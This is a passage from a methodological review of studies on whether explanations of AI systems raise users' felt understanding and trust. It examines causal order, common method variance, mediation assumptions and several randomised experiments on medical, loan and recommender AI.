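In *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, Shin (2021) studied explanations of why a service recommends particular news articles. Shin uses causability to mean the extent to which users can understand the explanations. Shin concludes that the explanations themselves generate trust and that causability gives users emotional confidence. In the model, Shin treats causability as an antecedent of explainability, reasoning that what people can understand determines what a system should explain and how.

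In Rehman, the path runs the other way, from explainability to understanding. The two constructs of understanding are close but not identical, since one is about the explanation and the other about the system. Both orders are reasonable, and the data from a single questionnaire fit either. A clear explanation can make someone feel that they understand, and finding a system easy to understand may lead someone to rate its explanations highly.

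Rehman's published correlations make it possible to put numbers on this for understanding and trust. Explainability (*E*) correlated with understanding (*U*) at 0.518 and with trust (*T*) at 0.527, and understanding correlated with trust at 0.582. The following calculation is not in Rehman's article. It uses these three constructs only and allows explainability a direct path to the final outcome. With the usual order, *E* → *U* → *T*, the indirect effect is

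*r*<sub>EU</sub> × (*r*<sub>UT</sub> − *r*<sub>EU</sub> *r*<sub>ET</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>EU</sub>²) = 0.518 × 0.422 ≈ 0.22

If trust and understanding swap places, so that people first come to trust a system and then feel that they understand it, the indirect effect is

*r*<sub>ET</sub> × (*r*<sub>UT</sub> − *r*<sub>EU</sub> *r*<sub>ET</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>ET</sub>²) = 0.527 × 0.428 ≈ 0.23

The reversed chain does very slightly better, but the difference is far too small to favour it. Each version has three coefficients for three correlations and reproduces all of them exactly, so no measure of fit could choose between the two. (Both figures exceed the 0.135 that Rehman reports for explainability, understanding and trust because the full model also includes accuracy, transparency and literacy as predictors.)

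A third version has no arrows between the constructs. Instead, each construct reflects how favourable a person's overall opinion of their chosen AI is. This opinion correlates at 0.685 with their rating of its explainability, 0.756 with felt understanding and 0.770 with trust. Multiplying these numbers in pairs reproduces Rehman's correlations of 0.518, 0.527 and 0.582. If this version is correct, improving only the explanations would not change trust.

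Larger models rule out some arrangements, because every missing arrow constrains the correlations. For example, if trust affects reliance only through self-assessed calibration, trust and reliance should correlate at 0.631 × 0.600 = 0.379. The actual correlation was 0.422, which is fairly close. But the reverse chain, from reliance through calibration to trust, implies the same 0.379. People may well trust a system because they are used to relying on it, and Rehman names this as one of the plausible alternatives.

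Researchers have modelled several of these paths in both directions. Wanner and colleagues note that earlier work disagrees about whether trust raises expected performance or the reverse. They modelled trust as the predictor and obtained a coefficient of 0.386. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* instead treats usefulness as a predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.402. The same study also tested trust and intensity of use in both directions, and obtained 0.106 for trust as a predictor of use and 0.108 for use as a predictor of trust. Either of these two regressions, reported alone, would seem to support a causal explanation.

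Pooling many studies does not help establish the order of the constructs. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This makes it more credible that the two go together, but even a precise correlation is compatible with every order of the constructs. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly would be more useful, since they could show whether felt understanding rises before or after trust.

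### Common method variance

Common method variance arises from the way people answer questionnaires. Some agree with most statements, others avoid the ends of the scale, and many try to sound consistent. These habits add to the correlations that researchers treat as evidence when they fit the model.

In the simplest case, the same share *m* of the variance in every score comes from such habits. If the true correlation between two constructs is *r*, the survey will show

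observed correlation = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m*

Two unrelated constructs would then correlate at *m*. The lowest correlation in Rehman's survey was 0.123, between AI literacy and reliance, so *m* can be at most about 12 percent unless those two are in reality negatively related. Removing that much from the three correlations above lowers the indirect effect of explainability on trust from 0.22 to 0.18. A favourable attitude to the chosen system could have inflated only the answers about that system, among which the lowest correlation was 0.221. Taking this as *m* lowers the indirect effect to 0.14. So method variance may have exaggerated the path a good deal, but variance of this uniform kind probably didn't create it. A bias that affects understanding and trust more than reliance could account for more of the path, and the correlations alone are not enough to rule one out.

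Researchers more often deal with the problem by means of a collinearity check that Kock proposed in 2015. It computes a variance inflation factor (VIF) for each construct:

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the construct's variance that all the other constructs together can predict. Values above 3.3 count as a sign of common method bias. In Rehman's survey they ranged from 1.61 to 2.82, and Rehman concludes that such bias is unlikely to account for the results, while adding that it cannot be ruled out entirely. Wanner and colleagues also found no value above 3.3 and report that they detected no bias.

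A VIF of 3.3 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.70, so a construct passes the check as long as the rest of the questionnaire predicts less than about 70 percent of its variance. Trust had the highest value in Rehman's survey, at 65 percent. The check also cannot separate method variance from real relations, because both raise *R*².

A hypothetical survey shows how lenient the limit is. Suppose that eight constructs are unrelated, but half of the variance in every score comes from response habits. All pairs would then correlate at 0.50, and a structural equation model would have significant paths between any constructs the researcher linked. The VIF of each construct would be only 1.78. Even if response habits made up 70 percent of the variance in every score, the VIFs would be 2.94, still under the limit. A low VIF is therefore weak evidence that the correlations are sound, although a high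 one is a reasonable warning.

*Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* and Bilal and colleagues used an older check, Harman's single-factor test, which measures how much of the variance across all items a single factor explains. Researchers usually accept anything below 50 percent. The figure was 25 percent in the first survey and less than 40 percent in the second. In a long questionnaire where the correlations between items are similar, the factor's share of the variance is close to the average correlation. Response habits could therefore make every pair of items correlate at almost 0.5, and the survey would still pass the test.

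The survey by Kleine and colleagues shows no sign of heavily inflated correlations, even though the same people rated everything in one session. Felt understanding correlated with trust at only 0.14 for the feedback tool and with intention at 0.08. The understanding item had six points, from not understanding the tool at all to understanding it extremely well, while most of the other items asked for agreement on a five-point scale. This change in format may have made it harder to answer out of habit. Much of the stronger link in other surveys may come from asking about understanding and trust in nearly the same way.

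Varying the explanation does not rule out a shared influence on ratings of understanding and trust when participants provide both ratings themselves. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people saw charts with and without an explanatory text, and the change in felt understanding predicted the change in trust with a coefficient of 0.682. Comparing each person's ratings across the two conditions removes the effect of constant habits, such as a general tendency to agree, but the text could still have raised both ratings by improving participants' mood or overall impression.

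## Randomised experiments that add an explanation

People who rate a system as well explained may differ from others in many ways, including how much they like new technology. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees an explanation. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the explanation. But as in the loan example, this does not settle whether felt understanding affects trust.

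### Text added to charts

In August 2026, Truss and colleagues tested the mediation claim with seven scenarios, each built around one chart. One chart ranked the attributes a model used to predict credit defaults, and another marked the area of a circuit board where a model had detected a fault. The others concerned heart attacks, mortality risk, bicycle rentals, manufacturing quality and guessing a person's occupation from their biography. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a text for each chart under six headings, covering the purpose of the AI, the type of chart, how to read it, what the chart showed in this case, an analogy and the practical implications.

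Each of the 128 participants went through all seven scenarios twice, once with the charts alone and once with the texts added, and the order of the two conditions was random. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 the statement "I understand how the model works" and another about trust in the model's prediction.

Average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the texts, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both were higher in every scenario, although the gain in trust was not significant for the biographies. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, felt understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30.

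The median gain in felt understanding was 0.143 points, equivalent to raising one of a participant's seven ratings by one point. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the texts than without them. Participants who seldom used XAI tools gained the most.

For the mediation analysis, Truss and colleagues averaged each person's ratings in each condition and took the difference. Leaving out a term for the person's overall level of felt understanding, which had no detectable effect, the regression is

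change in trust = *c′* + *b* × change in felt understanding + error

The constant *c′* is the direct effect, the change in trust that the model predicts for someone whose felt understanding did not change. It was 0.016, with a confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.104. With *a* = 0.351 and *b* = 0.682, the indirect effect is

*a* × *b* = 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239

with an interval from 0.115 to 0.380. The total effect was 0.255, so felt understanding appears to carry 94 percent of the gain in trust. That share is imprecise, since a direct effect at the top of its interval would reduce it to about 60 percent.

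The effect on trust is much less certain in the first half of the experiment alone, when each participant had seen just one version and the comparison is between two separate groups. Felt understanding was 0.349 points higher in the group with texts, almost the same as the overall figure, but trust was only 0.095 points higher (*p* = 0.40). Truss and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data, and the interval for trust (−0.126 to 0.315) does include the overall estimate. They also accept that this comparison does not independently confirm the effect on trust.

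The overall effect is the average of the two halves, so the difference in trust in the second half must have been about 2 × 0.255 − 0.095 = 0.415 points. The difference may have grown because the group who saw the texts first happened to be less trusting, or because participants who had now seen both versions could tell which one the researchers had improved and rated it accordingly. Among the 75 people who passed all the attention checks, the first-half difference was larger, at 0.281 points, and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

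The time participants spent on each page also raises doubts about what the texts did. The circuit board text is nearly 200 words long and takes most of a minute to read at an ordinary pace. Yet the median time on that page, including entering the ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. Few people can have read the whole text, but felt understanding rose more in this scenario than in any other, by 0.528 points. Across all scenarios, participants who gained more felt understanding tended to spend slightly less extra time on the pages with texts (*r* = −0.18).

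The gain may be real even if participants skimmed the texts, because a glance at what yellow and blue mean may be enough to read a heat map. But participants might also have felt better informed simply because an explanation was there. In the earlier run, the texts nearly doubled the median page time, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, but felt understanding and trust rose only slightly more than in the later run.

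Some texts also gave reasons for trust unrelated to how the model works. GPT-5.6 Sol had been told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so the circuit-board text included the finding that heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. A participant could find that reassuring without understanding the heat map. Two of the seven texts contained favourable accuracy figures and one contained an unfavourable figure. When Truss and colleagues left out all three scenarios, the gains were still 0.334 points for felt understanding and 0.224 for trust, so the figures cannot account for most of the effect.

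The remaining texts were still fluent and confident, and the instructions asked for each to end by explaining how the chart helps real users. Separating the effect of their content from the effect of their style would require a placebo, such as an equally long and polished text that conveys nothing about how the model decides. Shymanski and colleagues found that users were just as satisfied with uninformative explanations as with informative ones, which suggests that a placebo would work quite well.

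A comprehension test would have helped too. Truss and colleagues write that their results are consistent with either the texts improving people's grasp of the charts or the texts only creating an illusion of understanding. The study also measured each construct with just one item per scenario. "I understand how the model works" could mean that a participant can now read the chart, knows what the AI is for, or could predict its next output.

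### Assigned explanations and rated explainability

Hamm and colleagues found no gain in trust when they added an explanation. Participants judged whether signatures were forged, using a dashboard that showed an AI's verdict on each of 20 pairs of signatures. The AI was right on 16. For a randomly chosen group, the dashboard also coloured the pixels that had influenced the verdict, red where they suggested a forgery and green where they suggested a genuine signature. These participants could adjust the sensitivity of the colouring with a slider.

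Participants then rated the dashboard's usefulness, ease of use and explainability (how clearly it had shown its reasoning), as well as their trust in the AI. Hamm and colleagues analysed the outcomes twice, first by whether participants were randomly assigned to see the coloured pixels and then by how explainable they had rated the dashboard. The table shows the share of variance in each outcome associated with random assignment and with rated explainability.

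| Outcome | Explanation assigned by chance | Explainability as rated |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.19 |
| Ease of use | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.14 |
| Trust | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.13 |
| Correct answers | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Time taken | 0.19 | 0.00 (n.s.) |

n.s. = not significant at the 5 percent level.

A survey of the same people would have produced only the right-hand column, where, as in the structural equation models, people who find the system explainable also find it useful and trustworthy. The left-hand column shows that giving people an explanation had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Hamm and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explainable AI leads to higher usefulness and ease of use, which only the ratings support. The groups did differ in how long they took, which the researchers interpret as time saved.

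Rated explainability was related to all three opinions but not to the number of correct answers. We would expect this if the rating were partly a general judgement of the dashboard. The result is also compatible with real understanding, because someone can know why an AI reached its verdict and still be unable to tell when the verdict is wrong.

The null result for trust is weak evidence against the chain, because the study was small. Hamm and colleagues calculated that 63 participants in total would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but that is roughly the number needed in each group. They analysed 39 people without explanations and 40 with them, so they had about a 60 percent chance of detecting such an effect.

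The chain predicts a smaller gain in trust. The explanation raised the rating of explainability by 0.91 points on a seven-point scale, about half a standard deviation, and this rating correlated with trust at about √0.13 = 0.36. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain in trust of 0.18 standard deviations, which a study would need about 1,000 participants to detect reliably. Truss and colleagues found a gain in trust of about 0.27 standard deviations of the ratings, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

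The way Hamm and colleagues arrived at their 79 participants is a more serious problem. They randomly assigned 67 people to the group with explanations, then excluded 27 of them for moving the slider fewer than five times. The other group had no slider, so its indifferent participants could not be excluded in the same way. The 40 who remained in the explanation group may already have been more curious or more patient, and this alone could have raised their ratings. The usual remedy is to compare everyone as originally assigned, including those who ignored the explanation.

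Even the effect on rated explainability is doubtful. Hamm and colleagues planned to measure it with five items but dropped a negatively worded one to improve reliability. The two groups' averages on the remaining four items, 4.24 and 4.58, did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.31). Only the first item, on whether the dashboard "made its reasoning process clear to me", showed a significant difference, with averages of 3.74 and 4.65 (*p* = 0.03). They used this item alone from then on.

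Their argument for doing so is reasonable. The first item is about the reasoning behind a verdict, whereas the others are more about how the whole dashboard works, which coloured pixels do not reveal. But they made it after seeing which item differed. If the explanation had no effect and the five items were independent, at least one would still reach significance in about 23 percent of studies. These items correlate, so the figure would be lower here, but still well above the usual 5 percent.

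### Longer explanations and other roles for the AI

Other experiments vary what the explanation contains or what the AI is for. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues compared short and long explanations on fictional companies' websites. In the first study, 249 people received a personal health plan with an explanation of either 55 or 120 words. In the second, 235 people received a car insurance recommendation with an explanation of either 53 or 398 words. The short versions listed the factors behind the recommendation, and the long ones also described the calculation.

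In Nizette and colleagues' first study, the long explanation raised felt understanding by about 0.25 standard deviations, although they had expected long explanations to overload people. In the second study, the effect depended on how the explanation appeared. When it was on the page automatically, felt understanding averaged 3.62 with the short version and 3.88 with the long one. When participants had to click a button to read it, the averages were 3.64 with the short version and 3.59 with the long one.

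They suggest that having to manage the information themselves added to participants' mental load and cancelled the benefit of detail. A simpler possibility is that some participants never clicked the button, so the length of the explanation behind it could not affect their ratings.

Felt understanding had a small coefficient for the perceived competence of the AI, one of three aspects of trust in the model, at 0.19 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. "Perceived assurance" had much larger coefficients, at 0.61 and 0.58. But Nizette and colleagues define trust in technology as a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on a feeling of confidence or assurance. A measure of assurance is therefore close to a measure of trust, and a strong relationship between the two is unsurprising. In the first study, the effect of detail on perceived competence through felt understanding was 0.25 × 0.19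 = 0.05 standard deviations, not counting any further effect through assurance.

Every group in these experiments received an explanation, so the results are evidence about adding detail, not about whether to explain at all. The websites only pretended to analyse participants' data. Because there was no working recommender for the long explanation to describe, no participant's sense of understanding it could have been correct, yet adding detail still increased that sense. Nizette and colleagues themselves ask whether the mere presence of an explanation may create an illusion of understanding.

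An explanation can also lower trust. Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in healthcare*, asked 98 people in the UK to imagine themselves as patients consulting ChatGPT in 12 written cases. ChatGPT made the diagnosis in half of the cases and commented on a doctor's diagnosis in the other half. Its scripted reply gave reasons, a confidence of 81 percent, or no explanation. The table shows the average ratings on five-point scales.

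| Rating and role of ChatGPT | Reasons | Confidence of 81 percent | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, makes the diagnosis | 2.66 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Trust, comments on a doctor's diagnosis | 3.14 | 2.89 | 2.75 |
| Intention to use, makes the diagnosis | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.94 |
| Intention to use, comments on a doctor's diagnosis | 3.23 | 2.95 | 2.81 |

Giving reasons raised trust and intention when ChatGPT supported a doctor, and lowered both when it replaced the doctor. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or intention when averaged over the two roles. An experiment that tested only one role would have produced a clear result that did not hold for the other.

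The medical cases may explain some of this. Each combination of role and explanation had its own two cases, so participants never saw the same case with and without reasons. The cases were diabetes and pregnancy when ChatGPT made a diagnosis and gave reasons, and chickenpox and eczema when it made a diagnosis without reasons. People might well be warier of a chatbot that tells them they are pregnant, whatever reasons it gives. That reply also mentioned nicotine withdrawal as another possible cause, which would make a careful reader less certain. When ChatGPT supported a doctor, its reasons came with advice on further tests or treatment, so both the explanation and the advice changed.

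Wang and colleagues did not measure felt understanding, so the lower trust could mean that the reasons confused people, or that people understood them and found them unconvincing. In the second case, felt understanding might have risen while trust fell, as with the loan officers who learn from their charts that the software marks down certain postcodes.

### What random assignment leaves open

In the loan example, chance decided who saw the chart but not how well each officer felt they understood the software. To see how large the resulting error in *b* can be, imagine that the chart teaches officers nothing about the software but looks professional, and that it raises their general liking for the software by 0.5 points. When they rate how well they understand the software, their answers reflect this liking plus some random noise. Their trust ratings reflect the same liking, a little less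 strongly, plus noise of their own:

felt understanding = liking + noise

trust = 0.8 × liking + other noise

Felt understanding does not appear in the second equation, so it has no effect on trust. (Constants, which shift everyone's ratings equally, do not matter here.) Let liking have a variance of 0.75 among officers who saw the same screen, and let the noise in felt understanding have a variance of 0.25. The mediation analysis then gives:

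- *a* = 0.5, because the chart raises liking by 0.5 and felt understanding rises with it.
- *c* = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the total effect on trust.
- *b* = (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.6, the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of felt understanding.
- *a* × *b* = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the indirect effect.
- *c′* = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, the direct effect.

Felt understanding appears to produce three quarters of the chart's effect on trust, although it produces none of it. We would get the same coefficients if the chart had raised trust by increasing felt understanding, with each extra point of felt understanding adding 0.6 points of trust. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.30 and make the mistaken conclusion look more secure.

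Mediation appears more complete when the ratings of understanding contain less noise. Without any noise, *b* would be 0.8, the indirect effect would be 0.40, and the direct effect would be zero. Truss and colleagues averaged seven ratings for each person, which removes much of the noise, so the near-complete mediation in their experiment is not evidence against an explanation based on liking.

Some evidence suggests that liking affects such ratings. Hamm and colleagues asked participants whether they found the dashboard enjoyable, pleasant and fun. Enjoyment predicted rated explainability about as well as the explanation did, with shares of variance of 0.11 and 0.09. But enjoyment was also only a rating, and people may enjoy a dashboard because they find it clear.

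### Sequential ignorability

The statisticians Imai, Keele and colleagues worked out what would have to be true for the indirect effect to be causal. Write *M*(1) for the felt understanding that an officer would report with the chart and *M*(0) for what the same officer would report without it. Write *Y*(*x*, *m*) for the officer's trust if they had screen *x* (1 with the chart, 0 without) and felt understanding *m*. The causal indirect effect is the average across officers of

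*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

This is the trust an officer would lose if they kept the chart but their felt understanding fell back to what it would have been without the chart. The second term describes a situation that never occurs, since an officer who has the chart reports *M*(1). Researchers can estimate that term only by making an assumption about other officers.

Imai, Keele and colleagues call this assumption sequential ignorability. It has two parts, where *W* stands for characteristics that researchers measured before the experiment and ⊥ means "is independent of":

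1. {*Y*(*x′*, *m*), *M*(*x*)} ⊥ *X*, given *W*
2. *Y*(*x′*, *m*) ⊥ *M*(*x*), given *X* = *x* and *W*

According to the first part, officers who get the chart do not differ systematically from those who do not, and random assignment guarantees this. The second part requires that, among officers with the same screen and the same measured characteristics, those who feel they understand the software would not have trusted it more anyway. Nothing in the experiment guarantees that. (The assumption also requires that every level of felt understanding could occur with either screen.)

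Measuring more characteristics makes the second part more plausible but cannot guarantee it. The bank could record officers' statistical training and their attitude to new software before the experiment and include both in *W*. But *W* may contain only things that the chart has not affected, and the chart itself can make officers like the software. Asking officers afterwards how much they like the software and controlling for the answer would therefore not satisfy the assumption.

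Truss and colleagues compared each participant with themselves and controlled for their average felt understanding. Neither step establishes the second part, because the texts may have impressed some participants more than others.

### Sensitivity analysis

The data cannot show whether sequential ignorability holds, so Imai, Keele and colleagues proposed calculating how badly it would have to fail before the indirect effect disappeared. The regressions for felt understanding and trust each leave an error, the part of a person's rating that the regression does not account for. Sequential ignorability implies that the correlation between these two errors, ρ, is zero. An unmeasured influence that raises both ratings makes ρ positive. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect for a range of values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect reaches zero.

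In the simplest linear model, that value is the correlation between the mediator and the outcome among people in the same condition. In the example about liking, if felt understanding and trust each have a variance of 1, they correlate at 0.6 among officers with the same screen, so the indirect effect disappears at ρ = 0.6. This is also the true value of ρ, because liking accounts for the whole correlation.

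The published figures allow a similar calculation for the experiment by Truss and colleagues, although it is not in their article. Changes in felt understanding had a standard deviation of 0.748 and changes in trust one of 0.660, so the two correlated at about

0.682 × 0.748 / 0.660 = 0.77

The indirect effect would disappear only if a shared influence accounted for all of this correlation. The usual reading is that the result is therefore robust, because an unmeasured trait would rarely be so closely related to both ratings.

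This reading makes sense when the mediator and the outcome are clearly separate, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure and a later stroke. It is much less convincing when both are ratings the same person gives after each scenario. If researchers asked about trust twice in slightly different words and called the first answer the mediator, the two answers would correlate very highly. The indirect effect would then disappear only at a very high ρ, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they had found a robust mechanism. A high threshold is reassuring only if we already have reason to think that the two ratings measure different things and don't both reflect a general reaction to the text.

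The calculation also assumes that felt understanding comes before trust. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the text, so random assignment does not establish which came first. With trust as the mediator instead, the same published figures give an indirect effect on felt understanding of about 0.22 points, out of a total effect of 0.35. This leaves a larger direct effect than the original order does, which may mean that the texts affected felt understanding without involving trust. It could equally mean that felt understanding responds more strongly to a good impression than trust does. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change felt understanding independently of an explanation's other effects.

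## Experiments that change felt understanding and record willingness to use AI

Some researchers have used short tasks and diagrams designed to raise or lower how well people feel they understand an AI system, then recorded whether they were willing to use it, although changing this feeling alone may be impossible. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, took this approach to study why patients avoid medical algorithms that often outperform doctors. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, followed by a field study with online advertisements.

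### Doctors seem easier to understand

In the first experiment, participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for signs of cancer. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the process, wrote out its steps in order, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the dermatologist and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm, though the drop for the algorithm was not significant. People overrate their understanding of doctors more than their understanding of algorithms, according to this test for the illusion of explanatory depth.

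Algorithms may therefore seem opaque partly because people compare them with doctors, whom they wrongly believe they understand. A bank customer might likewise complain that software rejected their loan application for unclear reasons, without knowing how a human loan officer would have decided.

The illusion probably explains only part of the difference in felt understanding. After writing their explanations, participants still rated their understanding of the dermatologist 0.69 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, compared with 1.09 points before. One writing task may have removed only some of the illusion. People may also actually know more about doctors, since anyone who has had a mole checked has watched a dermatologist do it. The second rating was also self-reported, so this experiment cannot separate the two possibilities.

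In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar preference for human judgement in a much less serious matter, predicting which jokes people will find funny. According to *It's No Joke*, a press account of the study, it involved 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the humans. People were still averse to relying on the algorithm, partly because they believed human recommendations were easier to understand.

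An advantage of four percentage points is small, so people lost little accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. But the result separates felt understanding from accuracy, because the feeling drew people towards the slightly less accurate predictor. The evidence supports the claim that people want to feel they understand a recommender, which is weaker than Yeomans and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders must be understood as well as accurate.

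### What one diagram changed

Cadario and colleagues then tried to close the gap with explanations. In two experiments, they randomly assigned each participant to a doctor or an algorithm, with or without a diagram of how it diagnoses skin cancer. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes one diagram, which set out the ABCD rule: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photo of a mole with moles known to be benign or cancerous, and classifying it as low-risk if it closely resembled the benign ones. Participants then rated how likely they were to use a healthcare service that relied on the doctor or the algorithm. The table shows the averages on seven-point scales.

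| Experiment and rating | Doctor, no diagram | Doctor, diagram | Algorithm, no diagram | Algorithm, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: felt understanding | 5.31 | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| One experiment: intention to use | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
| The other: felt understanding | 5.20 | 6.15 | 4.50 | 5.92 |
| The other: intention to use | 5.73 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In one experiment, the diagram almost eliminated the doctor's advantage on both ratings. In the other, it left no significant difference in felt understanding, but participants still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points. People can evidently feel they understand a doctor and an algorithm about equally well and still prefer the doctor.

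In *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, a Harvard Business Review article, Cadario and colleagues give several other reasons for this preference. Patients believe that medical AI neglects their unique needs, performs worse than doctors, and cannot be held accountable for mistakes. A diagram about moles does not address the concern about accountability. The article's title also goes beyond what these two experiments tested, because participants rated their understanding and their intention to use the service, but not their trust. The results therefore bear only on the direct link from felt understanding to intention.

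We can estimate the strength of that link if we assume that the diagram affected intention only by raising felt understanding. The effect of one extra point of felt understanding is then

effect of the diagram on intention / effect of the diagram on felt understanding

For the algorithm, this gives 0.70 / 1.51 = 0.46 in one experiment and 0.83 / 1.42 = 0.58 in the other. For the doctor, it gives 0.14 / 0.48 = 0.29 and 0.34 / 0.95 = 0.36. So a one-point increase in felt understanding would correspond to an increase in intention of about 0.3 to 0.6 points.

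This calculation is not in the article. It compares only randomly assigned groups, so it does not need sequential ignorability, but it does assume that the diagram affected intention only through felt understanding. If the diagram also made the algorithm look more competent, for example, the figures for the algorithm are too high.

The explanations may well have made the algorithm seem more competent. The diagram with the library shows that the algorithm draws on many moles with a known diagnosis, and the ABCD rule sounds like sensible medicine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, show how much perceived competence can matter. They reanalysed experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who had claimed that people always prefer a human provider. Participants preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally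 well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had outperformed the human. A good track record can therefore make people willing to use medical AI even if they learn nothing about how it works.

The procedure may also have encouraged the expected answers. Participants who saw a diagram rated their understanding before and after seeing it, while the others rated it only once. Someone who answers 4, studies a diagram and then gets the same question again can easily guess that the researchers expect a higher number. They might then find it awkward to say they wouldn't use an algorithm they had just claimed to understand.

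It is also unclear whether demonstrated understanding improved, because participants took no comprehension test between the second rating and the question about use. They may well have learned that an irregular border makes the algorithm more likely to flag a mole, for example. Predicting whether it would flag a particular mole is much harder, and an average rating of 5.71 out of 7 seems high for people whose knowledge of the algorithm came from a single diagram.

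### Clicks on an advertisement

For the field study, Cadario and colleagues paid for Google search advertisements for SkinVision, a smartphone app that assesses the risk of skin cancer from photos. The advertisements ran for five days on a budget of 60 euros a day. One had a headline ending in "Checks mole", and the text below it said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other had a headline ending in "Checks mole shape/size/color", and the text said that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and color.

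Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on them 698 times. The click rate was 3.29 percent for the basic version and 6.36 percent for the version with the explanation. Cadario and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such explanations extends to field settings.

That conclusion depends on whether similar people saw the two advertisements, and Google's system does not ensure this. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, explains that advertising platforms choose which users see an advertisement partly based on its content, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, also warn that these studies "lack true random assignment". Here, Google might have shown the longer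 wording more often to people who had searched for changes in a mole's colour. Such people may be worried about a particular mole and ready to click on almost any skin-cancer app.

The published click rates and the total of 698 clicks imply that Google displayed the basic version about 6,300 times and the explanatory version about 7,700 times. A split this uneven would almost never occur if a fair coin toss had decided each display, which suggests that something else influenced delivery. This does not prove that the audiences differed.

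Even proper randomisation would not have shown why people clicked, because nobody asked those who saw the advertisements how well they felt they understood the algorithm. The longer wording may have made the app look more capable, or matched more of the words that people had searched for. Some may have clicked because they did not understand how an algorithm could judge a mole and wanted to find out, which is the opposite of the proposed mechanism but would have the same effect on the click rate.

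Other wording effects have little to do with understanding. Gai and Klesse (2019), in *the science behind recommended for you*, found that how often customers click on a recommendation depends on whether its explanation refers to other users or to similar items. A reference to other users suggests that people with similar tastes like the item, which may attract customers even if they don't understand the recommender any better.

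### Explanations that nobody reads

An explanation might raise felt understanding even when people never look at it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could access an explanation of it. Ostinelli and colleagues attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and also found that the illusory understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

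This manipulation has an advantage over Cadario and colleagues' diagrams because people who have read nothing have learned nothing about how the algorithm works. Any increase in their felt understanding must therefore be illusory, and the increase in reliance cannot come from demonstrated understanding.

The increase in reliance could still come from something other than felt understanding. Customers may rely on the algorithm because a company that offers to explain it seems honest. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would then rest on purpose instead of process. One result counts somewhat against this, because the effect depended on how useful people thought the explanation would be for using the algorithm more effectively. A sign of honesty should increase reliance even when the explanation has no practical use. The result makes sense if the prospect of an explanation makes people feel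 empowered, but that feeling might itself increase reliance, with felt understanding as a by-product.

In *Transparency Matters*, Malodia, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied how the design of explanations affects consumers' willingness to follow a recommendation, and propose psychological ownership and trust as the mediators. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, which seems closer to empowerment than to understanding. If an experiment measures only felt understanding, the effects of ownership or empowerment could be mistaken for effects of understanding.

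Ostinelli and colleagues' result may also explain why, in the insurance experiment by Nizette and colleagues, people who had to click a button to see the short explanation reported as much understanding as people who found it already on the page. Perhaps nearly everyone clicked, but the button alone may have been enough to make people feel they understood.

This situation is probably common outside the laboratory. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns that organisations can offer explanations that go unused. If a bank put a "Why this decision?" button on its loan officers' screens, the officers might feel better informed and follow the software more often without ever pressing it. The bank would then conclude from its survey of the officers that the explanations had worked.

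### Understanding the explanation and rejecting the advice

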